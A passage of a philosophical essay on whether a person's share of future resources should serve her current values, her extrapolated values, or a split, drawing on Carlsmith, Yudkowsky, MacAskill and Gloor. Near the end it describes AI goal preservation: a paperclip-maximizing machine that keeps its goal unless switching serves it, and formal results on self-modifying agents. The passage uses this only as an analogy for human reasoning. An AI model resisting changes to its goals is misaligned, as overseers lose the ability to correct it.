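# Splitting a share of the future between current and extrapolated values

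## What is being divided, and between which values

Some writers on the long-term future imagine its resources (stars, galaxies, and the time in which to use them) being divided among many people or groups. Each recipient has to decide which of their values their share should serve. They could use it for what they care about today, or for what they would care about after learning much more and reflecting for a very long time, which might be quite different. They could also hedge by splitting the share between the two. This hedge draws on decades of philosophical work on what an idealized version of a person would want and on how to act while unsure which moral theory is correct.

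The party is whoever receives a share of the future. Its current values are what it cares about now, including its views on how it ought to reflect. Its extrapolated values (many authors call them idealized values) are what it would care about after some specified process of learning and reflection. A split divides the party's share into two sub-shares, one for each set of values.

Suppose Mara will receive 1,000 units of resources, and think of each unit as a galaxy. Today she cares about human towns, families and the places she loves. After enough reflection she would hold different values, which we call her extrapolated values, but nobody can explain them to her now. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of light bouncing among tiny mirror-like machines.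 When Carlsmith asks whether any of it is conscious, his enlarged self says that the closest short answer is no, but that it is a bit like happiness and somewhat analogous to abstract jazz. Mara likewise cannot see the point of her extrapolated values at present.

### What extrapolation does

The simplest kind of extrapolation corrects one factual mistake. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), an essay on what goal to give a very powerful AI, describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but what Yudkowsky calls his "volition" is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. Putting half of Fred's stake on box A to respect his current choice would not help him get what he wants, so there is no reason to hedge. Hedging makes sense only when extrapolation changes a person's goals as well as their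 beliefs about how to achieve them.

Yudkowsky's full formula allows for that. He proposed that the AI act on humankind's coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what we would wish for "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". Knowing more covers cases like Fred's. Thinking faster includes thinking better. Someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks might, given another week, see a simpler way and prefer it. The third condition brings in our wishes about our own character. In another example, Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's volition. Growing up together means that the process models people influencing one another instead of extrapolating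 each person alone. The rest of the definition limits the output to points where the extrapolation converges and people's wishes cohere, and limits the input to desires that people would want counted.

Yudkowsky also graded extrapolations by distance, meaning how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. At short distance they would readily agree on hearing the explanation. At medium distance they would need long education and argument first. At long distance the result is blankly incomprehensible to them, and this is Mara's situation. He thought that distance should weaken positive instructions much faster than warnings. If our remote future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, though a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying the existing supply. (Further on in the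 same essay he demoted this rule from a fixed part of the design to a possible one.)

### One person's extrapolation and humanity's

Coherent extrapolated volition combines everyone's extrapolated volition into a single output. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, illustrates how it treats disagreement with an example in which nearly everyone, on reflection, would still not want to be turned into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings.

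Yudkowsky considered giving each individual their own extrapolated wish instead. He rejected this as a starting point because a collective process can later hand decisions to individuals, but separate individual processes cannot revise the rules that divide things among them. He allowed that it could make sense as a final arrangement. Mara's question arises within an arrangement like that, where the galaxies have already been allocated and only the use of her own 1,000 is undecided. For a single person, Arbital lists three directions of extrapolation: more knowledge, more arguments considered, and more self-knowledge, together with some more self-control.

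If the party is a group, it faces a smaller version of the collective problem, because its members may agree now and diverge as they reflect. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse grant that people with very different worldviews all value health, wealth and autonomy, and that many apparent moral disputes are really disputes about facts, but they think this supports only very limited kinds of moral convergence later on. One reason to share their doubt is that health and wealth help with almost any aim, so agreement about them is little evidence of shared aims. A town that sets aside a sub-share for its extrapolated values might find that it has several sets of them, and would then need to divide the sub-share among them.

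### Why an idealized self might count

Carlsmith uses "idealizing subjectivism" for the view that what is valuable for you is what an idealized you would value. More exactly, he says that something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, and because, that person would have certain attitudes towards it (desire, endorsement, commitment and the like) after some idealization procedure. Without the "and because", a believer in objective value could accept the definition, holding that a fully informed Mara would simply recognize a value that was already there. The idealizing subjectivist holds instead that the idealized Mara's attitudes make the thing valuable for her.

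The view appeals partly because it allows that people can be wrong about what to value without positing values that exist independently of them. In Carlsmith's examples, Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is a non-conscious robot. Cindy tries to raise average wellbeing, but would switch to total wellbeing if she learned more about where the average view leads. Harriet wants a colleague to suffer but wishes she didn't. Only Alfred is making Fred's kind of mistake. The procedure would change Cindy's and Harriet's ends, and their new ends could depend on which procedure is used: full information, vivid acquaintance with the facts, the removal of biases or unwanted desires, or a long negotiation among inner representatives. So "extrapolated values" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the procedure. Philosophers also dispute whether the hypothetical self that a procedure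 describes has any authority over the actual one, and that doubt supports much of the case for keeping the whole share for current values.

Current values need not be homely, nor extrapolated values strange, though Mara's example might suggest it. *Stratified Utopia* (2025), an essay about giving nearby resources to "mundane" values and distant ones to "exotic" values, divides values differently. Human-scale quantities are enough to satisfy mundane values, while exotic values keep gaining as resources grow. The author holds both kinds today, and lists weekend parties alongside maximizing total wellbeing. The essay also concedes that mundane values might, after idealization, call for distant galaxies too. Willingness to reflect can also vary within one person. The author's wish to protect a family would lead them to resist any process of reflection that disrupted it, but they are more open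 to reflection on their exotic values.

### Dividing, mixing and drawing lots

Mara can hedge in several ways. She can divide the resources, using some galaxies for each set of values. She can use the whole share to pursue a single objective, a weighted sum of both sets of values. Or she can draw lots and use the whole share for whichever set wins. The first two are easy to confuse because people describe both as "fifty-fifty".

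Three projects show the difference. Project A builds towns, and each galaxy used for it is worth 10 points by Mara's current values and none by her extrapolated values. Project C builds the thing she cannot understand, and each galaxy is worth 10 points by her extrapolated values and none by her current ones. Project B is a hybrid, perhaps towns whose buildings double as the strange machinery, and each galaxy is worth 8 points by her current values and 8 by her extrapolated ones.

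| Use of the 1,000 galaxies | Points by current values | Points by extrapolated values |
|---|---|---|
| 500 to A, 500 to C | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| All to B | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Coin toss: all to A or all to C | 10,000 or 0 | 0 or 10,000 |

If Mara divides the share equally between her current and extrapolated values, and each half goes to the project that is best by those values, A and C get 500 galaxies each. The whole share then averages 5 points per galaxy by either set of values. If she instead maximizes 0.5 × (current points) + 0.5 × (extrapolated points), a galaxy scores 5 in A, 5 in C and 8 in B, so all 1,000 galaxies go to B. This outcome is better than the equal split by both sets of values.

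B can win even if the weights aren't equal. With a weight of *w* on current values, a galaxy scores 10*w* in A, 8 in B and 10(1 − *w*) in C, so B wins whenever *w* is between 0.2 and 0.8. Outside that range, the weighted objective puts every galaxy into A or every galaxy into C, and the values with less weight get nothing. At a weight of 0.85 on current values, for example, Mara's extrapolated values get nothing, whereas dividing the galaxies in proportion to the weights would leave them 150.

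The philosopher Toby Ord made the underlying point in a talk, using near-term and long-term value as the two sides. His point is recorded in the comments on *Towards a Weaker Longtermism*, a forum post by Davidmanheim (2021) that proposed giving the near and far future roughly equal weight. Benjamin Todd asked whether this meant using an equally weighted value function or spending half of one's energy on each cause, and suspected that the two would lead to different choices. Elliott Thornley then recalled Ord's case, in which someone who splits their resources funds A and C, while someone who follows the weighted function funds only B. The 10s and 8s are one possible set of numbers for that case.

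*Funding Public Projects* (Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, 2020) analyses the same structure with two independent donors. Each has one unit of money and a pet project worth slightly more than 1 per unit to that donor and nothing to the other. A compromise project is worth 1 per unit to both. The donors face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does best by funding their own pet project whatever the other does, yet each then gets slightly more than 1 when both could have had 2 by funding the compromise. The paper proves that with at least three projects and two donors, no rule that spends each donor's money only on that donor's favourites can always avoid such waste. Mara's sub-shares would be in this position if separate managers ran them. The manager of the current sub-share would get 5,000 points from A and 4,000 from B, whatever happened to the other 500 galaxies.

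Two managers who could make a binding agreement would both choose B, so the waste comes from dividing the galaxies and then forbidding trade. Todd similarly qualified his own question, noting that the two proposals may be equivalent if "energy" means votes from one's inner parts. Moral parliaments, imagined assemblies in which representatives of moral views hold seats and bargain, divide influence in this way.

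The weighted objective has its own difficulty because it needs a common scale. *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a flood that threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. The person at the scene is equally confident in two theories. The first counts all the animals equally, and the second counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. Blocking the giraffes' shaft with bricks scores 10 on both theories. Blocking the canaries' shaft scores 20 on the first theory and 5 on the second. Blocking neither saves some of each species and scores 16 and 8 respectively. Dividing the bricks between the shafts kills all the animals, so a literal split is the worst option on both theories.

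Which option is best by the weighted objective depends on how each theory's scores are scaled, even if the weights stay the same. When the raw scores are averaged, the canaries get 12.5 and blocking neither gets 12. If each theory's best option counts as 1, blocking neither wins, with 0.8 against 0.75. Davidmanheim faced this problem when replying to Thornley, and had to explain that the proposal gave the entire value of the future at most half the weight, which is different from counting each unit of future value at half. In Mara's case, 10 points on one scale match 10 on the other only because the example stipulates it.

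Drawing lots gives each set of values a share only in expectation. Brandl and colleagues point out that dividing a fixed sum among projects is equivalent to a probability distribution over them, and a fair coin toss between A and C gives each set of values an expected 5,000 points. But whichever way the coin lands, one set of values gets nothing. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a report for the Happier Lives Institute, Lloyd (2022) discusses a donor with 60% credence (degree of belief) in one theory and 40% in another, and assumes that neither theory is risk-loving, meaning that by each theory a certain donation is at least as good as a gamble with the same expected amount. On that assumption, Mara never does worse by dividing than by tossing the coin, and she does much better if either set of values needs only a few galaxies. Lots are still useful for things that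 cannot be divided. In an example from Arbital, two people want juice, but only one kind can be brought. The helper should look for a kind that both would like and, failing that, flip a coin to decide whose preference wins. The coin might also suit Mara's home town, since there is only one.

### The positions and what divides them

One position gives all 1,000 galaxies to Mara's extrapolated values, since those are what she would want if she understood what she was choosing. The opposite position gives them all to her current values, since those are the only ones she actually has. The remaining position is to split them. *Stratified Utopia* suggests that a split can leave both sides almost fully satisfied, at least when it is between mundane and exotic values. With 1% of the cosmos, the mundane values are 99% satisfied, and the exotic values lose only 1% by giving up that share. The same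 is true for Mara only if a small share of the galaxies would nearly satisfy her current values, and a love of towns and families may or may not be satisfied with so little.

Those who favour a split still have to set the weights. They might use Mara's credence that her extrapolated values are the right ones to act on, or the weights that the present and extrapolated Mara would agree on if they bargained. Projects A and C do not conflict, but in other cases one sub-share could be used for things that the other set of values condemns. Consent is also disputed, because only the present Mara can agree to anything. Yudkowsky held that a person helping a friend should extrapolate no further than the friend would readily agree to, and Mara cannot readily agree to what she cannot understand. A split might answer that worry, or it might only be a bargain with an extrapolated Mara who does not exist.

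## The case for giving the whole share to extrapolated values

Those who would give all 1,000 galaxies to Mara's extrapolated values think that any galaxies she holds back for her current values (a reserve) would do more good if controlled by someone who had thought for much longer. They can believe this without thinking that her current values are bad. Four independent arguments support their view.

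### Correcting mistakes

Mara's current values almost certainly contain mistakes that she would want to fix. Carlsmith gives several examples in *On the limits of idealized values*. Betty feels passionately about a cause, but would reject those feelings if she knew they came from a wish to impress her friend Beatrice. Denny is inclined to spend $10,000 on a grand piano, though he knows the money could save several lives from malaria, and he would donate it if he imagined those lives more vividly. Francene prefers New York to San Francisco, San Francisco to Los Angeles, and Los Angeles to New York. She pays to swap her vacation tickets to match these preferences, and a reserve for her current values would fund more swaps.

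Mara has already fixed most of the mistakes she can see in her values, so any galaxies she reserves for her current values will also serve mistakes she hasn't noticed and can't exclude. History suggests there are many. Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, asks readers to imagine that the ancient Romans had locked in their morals 2,000 years ago, and he thinks most people today would also do worse by their own standards if they locked in theirs. Mara mainly objects that her extrapolated values are strange, but as the forum post *A principled conservative impulse* points out, many important moral truths sounded ridiculous to earlier generations. Evolution is another reason to doubt her current values. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shaped at least some of our values in a way that undermines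 them. If Mara favours her family only because her ancestors left more descendants that way, the strength of her feeling is poor evidence that she is right to favour them.

The historical evidence is weaker than it looks. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse note that modern values shaped the people now judging the past, so it is unsurprising that those people see improvement. Some moral views would judge history differently. For total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, the shift to smaller families has arguably been an enormous loss. If American women had kept having at least four children each, the country would now have more than a billion people.

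A reserve also doesn't have to preserve every kind of mistake. Mara could tell whoever manages it to act on the best available facts, and Betty wouldn't need a million years of reflection to learn why she took up her cause. Extrapolation would then change only what Mara ultimately cares about, and those changes are corrections only if the extrapolation procedure has the authority to correct her, which Carlsmith doubts. So this argument is a good reason to give any reserve a well-informed manager, but it doesn't show that the reserve should be zero.

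### A narrow target

MacAskill and Moorhouse claim that, unless people make a serious, coordinated effort to bring about the best outcomes, only a narrow range of likely futures captures most of the achievable value. They call this "no easy eutopia" and compare reaching such a future to sailing to a small, distant island. If they are right, using a galaxy without much reflection will probably produce only a small part of the value it could.

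Suppose a galaxy of towns has 1% of the value of a galaxy put to its best use. If Mara gives all 1,000 galaxies to towns, she gets the value of 10 galaxies put to their best use. If reflection finds that use, an equal split gets her 505 and no reserve gets her 1,000. Reserving ten galaxies for towns would lower the total by 9.9, or about 1%, so the argument is much stronger against a large reserve than against a small one.

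The case also depends on reflection leading people to an accurate view of what makes the future good, and MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that most people's reflection would. For a whole society to reach a good future this way, most people with power would have to arrive at that view and also want to act on it. People agree on a good deal now, but they have done very little moral reflection. More reflection could drive them apart, just as two people who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. Technology could also widen small disagreements. For example, a life optimized for pleasure might become a uniform state of bliss with hardly any preferences in it, and someone who values the satisfaction of preferences would think that a poor life.

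Advanced AI could help people reflect. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine each person running billions of simulated reflections, each spanning millions of years. That should remove most factual errors and bad reasoning, but people would still start from different intuitions and prefer different ways of reflecting.

Their main argument considers both moral realism and anti-realism. If realism is true, some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Reflective people are then more likely to agree, but most of them would probably find the truth alien, and they might not act on it. If believing a moral claim necessarily motivates people, they may avoid learning claims that go against their interests. If it doesn't, they may learn the truth and ignore it. If anti-realism is true, there is no such truth, so nothing leads different people to the same values. Even two people who became classical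 utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and what sort of brain or machine produces them most efficiently.

This matters less for Mara than for a whole society, because only one person's reflection has to succeed. If realism is true, the case for giving her whole share to her extrapolated values is stronger. Reflection is then her best chance of finding the truth, but she might refuse to act on it once she heard it, so she has a reason to commit the galaxies beforehand.

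If anti-realism is true, the difficulty lies in Mara's own reflection. She would have to decide how much weight to give simple principles against particular intuitions, and how far from her starting point she is willing to go. She might decide differently in slightly different runs of the same procedure. If each run produced its own narrow target, the galaxies would be used almost perfectly by the standards of the run she followed and mostly wasted by the standards of the others.

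### Whether a wiser Mara would build the towns anyway

The third argument is that a reserve is unnecessary, because a wiser Mara would look after the present Mara without being told to. Soares similarly guesses that running his own extrapolated volition would give much the same result as running humanity's, because his would care about fairness and people's ability to choose their own future. He thinks it might simply hand the decision to humanity's.

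Suppose the wiser Mara would give 30 galaxies to towns. If the present Mara reserves 10 for them, the wiser Mara adds 20, and if the present Mara reserves 30, the wiser Mara adds none. The towns get 30 in both cases. If the present Mara reserves 100, the towns get 70 more than the wiser Mara thinks they should. A reserve therefore changes the outcome only when it is larger than what the wiser Mara would have given, and in that case the present Mara is overruling her wiser self, who knows more.

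But if reflection ends Mara's attachment to towns, the wiser Mara gives them nothing, and any towns get built only because of a reserve of 30. The present Mara would want a reserve in that case. The redundancy argument works only if her extrapolated values still give weight to her present attachments.

Extrapolated values may not preserve a person's current attachments. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask readers to imagine buying a birthday present for a partner while suspecting that, after countless years of ethical reflection, they could no longer justify giving the partner's interests any special importance. A wiser Mara who thought this way might want good lives for everyone, including the present Mara, and still see no reason to build these particular towns. Soares's guess about himself is little help here, because the values he lists (fairness, human potential, moral progress) are impartial,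 and impartial values seem much more likely to survive long reflection than love for one's home town.

### The wager on convergence

If many different extrapolation procedures would lead Mara to roughly the same values, there is probably something for her to discover, and she would miss it by relying on her current values. If the procedures would lead her to many different values, then according to the wager, none of these are better than the others or than her current values, so she loses nothing by deferring to her extrapolated values. If she might gain a lot and can't lose, she should defer even if she thinks convergence is unlikely.

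MacAskill and Moorhouse give a related argument for acting mostly as though humans, aliens and AIs would broadly converge. One of their reasons is that people can do more good if this is true. If there is almost no convergence, someone with a billionth of the world's power who multiplied it a hundredfold might raise the value of the future by one part in a million. They think a person could do more good than that in a world with broad convergence by working to improve the future for everyone. This reason doesn't apply to Mara, who gets 1,000 galaxies either way. Their other reason, which they call much more debatable, might apply to her. MacAskill cares more about what happens if there is broad convergence, because he expects that his reflective values would then be cosmic in scale, whereas without convergence they would probably stay closer to common sense. If the same is true of Mara's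 values, she might not lose the towns by deferring, even if nothing converges.

The philosophical writer Lukas Gloor disputes the claim that someone who takes the wager has nothing to lose. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor compares moral views to mountains behind fog. If the fog lifts and everyone can see a single mountain, moral realism is true. If there are several, then several moral views are complete and coherent, and thoughtful people can reasonably choose different ones. The wager works for someone who sees several and has no favourite, because they can keep looking without losing anything. But someone who has already chosen a mountain would have to give it up. Gloor thinks this loss would be just as bad as missing the true morality, because in both cases a conviction rests on the features of a view that make it seem worth building a life around, and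 other people's agreement doesn't add to those.

Let *p* be the probability that the procedures converge, *G* what Mara gains by deferring if they do, and *L* what she loses if they don't. She should defer if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*. In the wager, *L* is zero, so any chance of convergence is enough to justify deferring. If her love of towns makes *L* as large as *G*, she should defer only if convergence is more likely than not.

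But non-convergence doesn't always mean a loss. Carlsmith suggests that a person whose possible idealized selves disagree might still reasonably expect any of them to create a better world than the person would without reflecting. If so, *L* would be negative, and Mara should defer whether or not the procedures converge. She needs to know whether most of those selves would throw away something that she is right to keep.

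Gloor doesn't conclude that people with convictions should stop reflecting. An open-minded reflection strategy involves trying to learn as much as possible before settling on any view, while a conservative one protects certain convictions from the start. Most strategies lie in between, and Gloor thinks both extremes are a mistake for nearly everyone. Even the most open-minded person has to form convictions eventually, or the reflection never produces an answer. They also have to make judgment calls before they begin, such as whom to reflect with, whether to enhance their mind, and in what order to meet new ideas. Gloor would ask why Mara can't trust herself about towns if she can trust herself with these decisions.

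A conservative extrapolation procedure can make reserving nothing for current values similar to splitting the share. Mara could give all 1,000 galaxies to her extrapolated values while specifying a procedure that might revise her views on how many people there should be but not her love of home. No galaxies would be reserved for her current values, but the towns they favor would still be built.

One reader of Gloor's post asked how it could be safe to form moral convictions while we are so confused about consciousness. Gloor agreed that it makes sense to defer questions about consciousness, but thought that people can decide now whether to live for themselves or for others, because that choice doesn't depend much on future science. By that reasoning, Mara should let her wiser self judge whether simulated townspeople would have experiences, but she can already be confident that she loves her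 home.

### When reflection goes badly

Wei Dai, who writes about philosophy and AI safety, worries that reflection could corrupt people's values. Machine learning systems often fail on inputs that differ from their training data or are designed to fool them, and Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be more robust. A person who reflects for a million years with superhuman advisers would encounter many unfamiliar ideas and many designed to mislead. Dai also points out that human deliberation is closely tied to competition for resources and status. Gloor thinks that reflection without this competition might be more careful, or might produce extreme values disconnected from what ordinarily motivates people.

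Gloor lists further ways for reflection to fail. Someone might start an experiment to learn about pleasure, spend centuries in it and forget their ideals. Attackers might simulate a person's reflection to influence its outcome. Some arguments might persuade people only by exploiting quirks of the human mind. Gloor imagines a candy so delicious that people would give up all their other values for more of it, and suggests that from the inside this could feel like being won over to a candy-centred morality. Mara would be just as sure of her new values if reflection had corrupted her as if it had made her wiser, so we couldn't tell from her confidence which had happened. If it had corrupted her, a reserve would at least keep some galaxies out of her control.

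Soares thinks that once humanity is out of immediate danger, it can take as long as it needs to choose a good process for extrapolating values, and that there are many careful and indirect ways to choose one. Dai is less optimistic and suspects that we would first need a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy at all. A commenter on Soares's essay objected that no such process is neutral, because anyone choosing one relies on their own values to do so.

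Defenders of deference have a better answer, that reflection only has to be more trustworthy than relying on current values. Mara's current values also came from a process that nobody checked, and Gloor accepts that human fallibility counts against forming convictions now as well as against trusting a long reflection. This might well show that her extrapolated values are the better bet for most of the galaxies, but it doesn't show that they should get all of them.

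### What would make a zero reserve right

Mara could set aside just one galaxy for towns. If reflection goes well and the wiser Mara would have built at least that many towns anyway, the reserve changes nothing. If it goes well and she would rightly have built none, the reserve wastes a thousandth of the share. But if reflection corrupts her values, or leads her to discard something she was right to keep, that galaxy may contain the only towns she ever gets.

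If the reserve has a 50% chance of being wasted and a 5% chance of saving the only towns, then a zero reserve is right only if those towns are worth less than ten times as much to Mara as using the same galaxy for her extrapolated values. That could be true of someone with no strong attachments. But Mara loves particular places, so for a zero reserve to be right, either the chance of a bad reflection would have to be far below 5%, or one galaxy in a thousand would have to make a great difference by the standards of her extrapolated values.

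## The case for keeping the whole share for current values

Mara could instead use all 1,000 galaxies for towns, families and the places she loves, even if she thinks some of her current values are mistaken. The best defenders of this position admit that she makes many mistakes, but they deny that a hypothetical Mara, at the end of a process nobody has run, has the authority to overrule her. Most of the argument for this comes from Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values*. Carlsmith is criticizing a view that attracts him, since he calls idealizing subjectivism something like his best guess about the nature of value.

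### Mirrors or puppies

Carlsmith imagines having to create one of two worlds. One is a world of light and tiny mirrors, the favourite of his galaxy-brained self. The other is full of happy puppies playing in the grass, and he can see for himself why that would be good. His galaxy-brained self warns him that choosing the puppies would be a mistake of "truly ridiculous severity", but can't explain why, because the explanation requires concepts that a human brain can't hold.

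They both know that Carlsmith would want the mirrors if he went through the same procedure. But he would also want paperclips if someone rewired him to want them. So he can't tell, just from predicting that he would later agree, whether he would have learned something or turned into somebody else.

A person's beliefs, habits and wants are tangled together, so nobody can make someone far more knowledgeable while holding their values fixed. Engineers could do this with a machine that stored its goal in one place, because they could check the goal after each upgrade and reject any upgrade that had altered it. For an idealizing subjectivist, a person's real values are whatever the right procedure produces, so nobody can use them to find that procedure.

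It also matters how much the procedure would change Mara. Carlsmith points out that nobody decides whether to put down an old dog by asking what the dog would want if it had a brain the size of a galaxy. That enlarged mind would have very little to do with the dog. He admits that this worry is hazy, since humans may differ from dogs in relevant ways. Still, Mara's extrapolated values come from a mind so far beyond hers that she might reasonably ask what makes that mind her own.

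### Insight and manipulation

In the previous section, Gloor worried that reflection might corrupt Mara without her noticing. Carlsmith's deeper worry is that there may be no fact about whether it has corrupted her. In one of his examples, a novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. Before reading it, he considers the book brainwashing, but afterwards he would think it had shown him a better way to live. Carlsmith's other example, a machine whose users come to regard the bliss it produces as the highest good, is much like Gloor's candy.

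One possible test is whether the persuasion would have worked whatever its content. If an orator could convince Mara of anything, the fact that he has convinced her of something is no reason to trust it. But Mara's love of her home town, the attachment she is most anxious to protect, fails this test, since she would have loved a different town if she had grown up there. The novel that might destroy that love passes, because it works only through what it contains.

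When an orator persuades someone that two plus two is five, we can check the answer. If there are no independent truths about what to value, Mara has nothing to check the mirrors against. (If there are such truths, much of this argument lapses, and she is back with the realist's case for reflection.)

### Choosing the procedure

Someone who wants to give extrapolated values authority has to say which procedure produces them. The most natural choice is one that gives Mara full information, because she would then have nothing left to learn about the world. This procedure has the advantage of not depending on her attitudes, but two Maras could learn the same facts in a different order and end up with very different values. Carlsmith compares this to meeting someone who loves the Stoics and cryptocurrency, moving to Delaware with her, reading Seneca and making libertarian friends. Most people's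 values depend partly on accidents like these, and he sees no guarantee that a grander process would be free of them.

Full information also doesn't resolve Mara's inner conflicts. If she can't work out from the facts she knows today how to weigh a simple principle against a strong intuition, it is unclear why more facts would help. If there is no truth about value, she can't favor simple principles for the reason scientists favor simple theories, which is that they are often true. Adding other requirements, such as empathy or a calm mood, raises the same problem, because someone has to decide that the values Mara holds when calm count for more than those she holds when upset, and the facts don't settle that.

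She could use whichever procedure she favours now, which seems the obvious choice for a subjectivist, but she may favour several. Telling her to choose among them by the best procedure is like telling a group that can't agree on a voting system to vote on it. Relying on the procedure she favours would also, oddly, give her views about reflection priority over everything else she cares about. Harriet wants her colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't want this. Most of us want the wish to take priority, but it is still only a desire, and we need some reason to rank it above the other.

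Worse, Mara could no longer be wrong about how to reflect. Some people would choose to fix their beliefs early and never learn anything that might upset them. Carlsmith doubts that we should treat such a choice as beyond criticism, and notes that people revise their ways of reflecting in light of the results. If Mara learned that her favourite way of reflecting would end her love of home, she might conclude that it was flawed. Her love of home can count as evidence against the procedure, even though the procedure's result can also count against her love of home.

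That leaves the procedure Mara would choose if she were already idealized, but this is circular, because we would first need a procedure for idealizing her. We could avoid the circle by requiring only that the person who comes out of a procedure endorse having gone through it. But almost any process that installs a stable set of values would pass this test, so passing is hardly evidence in a procedure's favor. Suppose one procedure makes Mara love the mirrors, another makes her an egoist, and crude brain surgery makes her care only about paperclips. The last Mara endorses the surgery because it led her to make paperclips, which are now all that matters to her. The other two endorse their own procedures just as strongly.

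More checking doesn't obviously help. Suppose ten copies of Mara think for a thousand years, and another ten spend a thousand years examining each step. Carlsmith wonders why we should stop there, when a hundred copies could take a billion years. Any process he specifies might contain a mistake that a longer one would catch.

This regress is a serious problem for anyone who thinks the procedure's output defines what is valuable, but Carlsmith says explicitly that it isn't an objection to finding a process better than one's present self. Mara could let herself change in small steps, approving each one before she takes it. Approval in advance is worth more than approval afterwards, because the new values can't yet influence her judgment. After a thousand steps, though, the Mara giving approval might have little in common with the one who started, so the early steps seem much safer than the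 whole series.

### Advisers

Carlsmith concludes that our hypothetical selves are advisers, and that we choose how far to listen to them. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject this self. Even if the friend would become like Voldemort under certain conditions, that is one more fact about him, and he still has to decide what to do about it. Carlsmith would say the same even if every idealization procedure gave the same result, so convergence alone wouldn't oblige Mara to hand over her galaxies.

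He also argues that choice can't be postponed forever. If a fully informed Mara believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information, that belief gives her no guidance, because she already has full information. At some point she has to choose without consulting a better version of herself. If even she has to do this, it is hard to see why the present Mara may never do the same.

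But Carlsmith isn't recommending that anyone ignore the advice. He sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that has unlimited patience and can travel anywhere in space and time, but is not much cleverer than he is. He trusts this ghost a lot, partly because it is still recognizably him. When he imagines many such ghosts building a civilization and growing steadily stranger, he readily defers to them at first but then loses confidence. He also thinks broad agreement among his possible selves is worth something. For example, none of the plausible ones would spend their resources eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him.

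On this view, Mara may either keep all 1,000 galaxies for her current values or give 400 of them to her extrapolated values. So she doesn't have to defer to her extrapolated values, but it would take a further argument to show that she shouldn't defer to them at all.

### Judging a change by the values one has now

The best candidate for an argument that current values should keep the whole share comes from work on AI. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes a machine that has the goal of maximizing paperclips and is deciding whether to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems instead. It chooses whichever option would lead to more paperclips. Normally that means keeping its goal, even though it would be fully satisfied with the new one after switching. It would switch in some cases, such as when someone orders it to and it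 calculates that obeying will lead to more paperclips than refusing.

Mara can reason in the same way. By her current values, keeping the whole share scores 10,000 points and giving it all away scores 0. Her extrapolated self would reverse these scores, but Mara doesn't use that self's scores to judge her options.

Omohundro argued in 2008 that any intelligent system will tend to preserve its goals, because its future versions are then more likely to achieve them. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized this argument and worked out when it holds. They found that the ability to modify oneself is harmless if and only if the agent foresees what the modifications will do and judges the future by its current utility function, a numerical measure of what it wants.

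To see why that last condition matters, let *V*₀ be Mara's values today, *V*ₜ her values at a later time *t*, and *s*ₜ the state of the world at that time. She could maximize the expected sum of *V*₀(*s*ₜ) over all future times, judging every moment by today's values. Or she could maximize the expected sum of *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ), judging each moment by the values she holds then. But under the second rule she could get a perfect score without building anything, by taking a drug that made her love empty galaxies, and few people would consider that a good use of the share.

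I think this is a good argument against caring about the satisfaction of whatever values one happens to end up with. It is a weaker argument against extrapolation, because Mara could also judge every moment by the values she would reach through one particular procedure she trusts, which is consistent with the mathematics.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that dropping a goal isn't irrational, though they accept that keeping one usually helps to achieve it. Their character Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. She gives up this goal on Monday night and turns down a slice on Tuesday. No one offered her cake on Monday, and by Tuesday she no longer had the goal, so she never failed to pursue a goal she had at the time.

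In an online discussion of the timing problem, a critic gave the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the desire to finish. The critic thinks Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and is giving up something she needs to get one. That seems right to me, at least if she wants the wall to be blue and not just to paint whenever she feels like it.

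Mara's case is easier than either of these, because someone could use a model to work out her extrapolated values without changing her. If she signed the galaxies away, she would still love towns afterward, and nobody would build them. Even if Ronya did nothing irrational, Mara would be failing by the standards she holds throughout.

People can make the same case on behalf of a whole generation. If those alive today divided the future among themselves, critics might call it a tyranny of the present. A defender can answer that rational agents pursue what they value, and that anyone who wants to maximize total wellbeing can use their own share to do so. The defender can also refuse to imagine not knowing whether they will live early or late, because they do know. And if there is a sound argument for giving more weight to later people, a superintelligent adviser working for people alive today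 would find it and act on it.

That last reply allows for some extrapolation, because an adviser who acts on arguments that its client hasn't yet heard, but would accept, is extrapolating. The definition of current values makes this hard to avoid, because it includes Mara's views on how she ought to reflect. If she already wants a wiser version of herself to have a say, then goal preservation gives her a reason to protect that wish along with the towns. The argument supports a zero sub-share for her extrapolated values only if she doesn't want that version to have a say, or wants it much less than she wants towns.

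### Why idealize at all?

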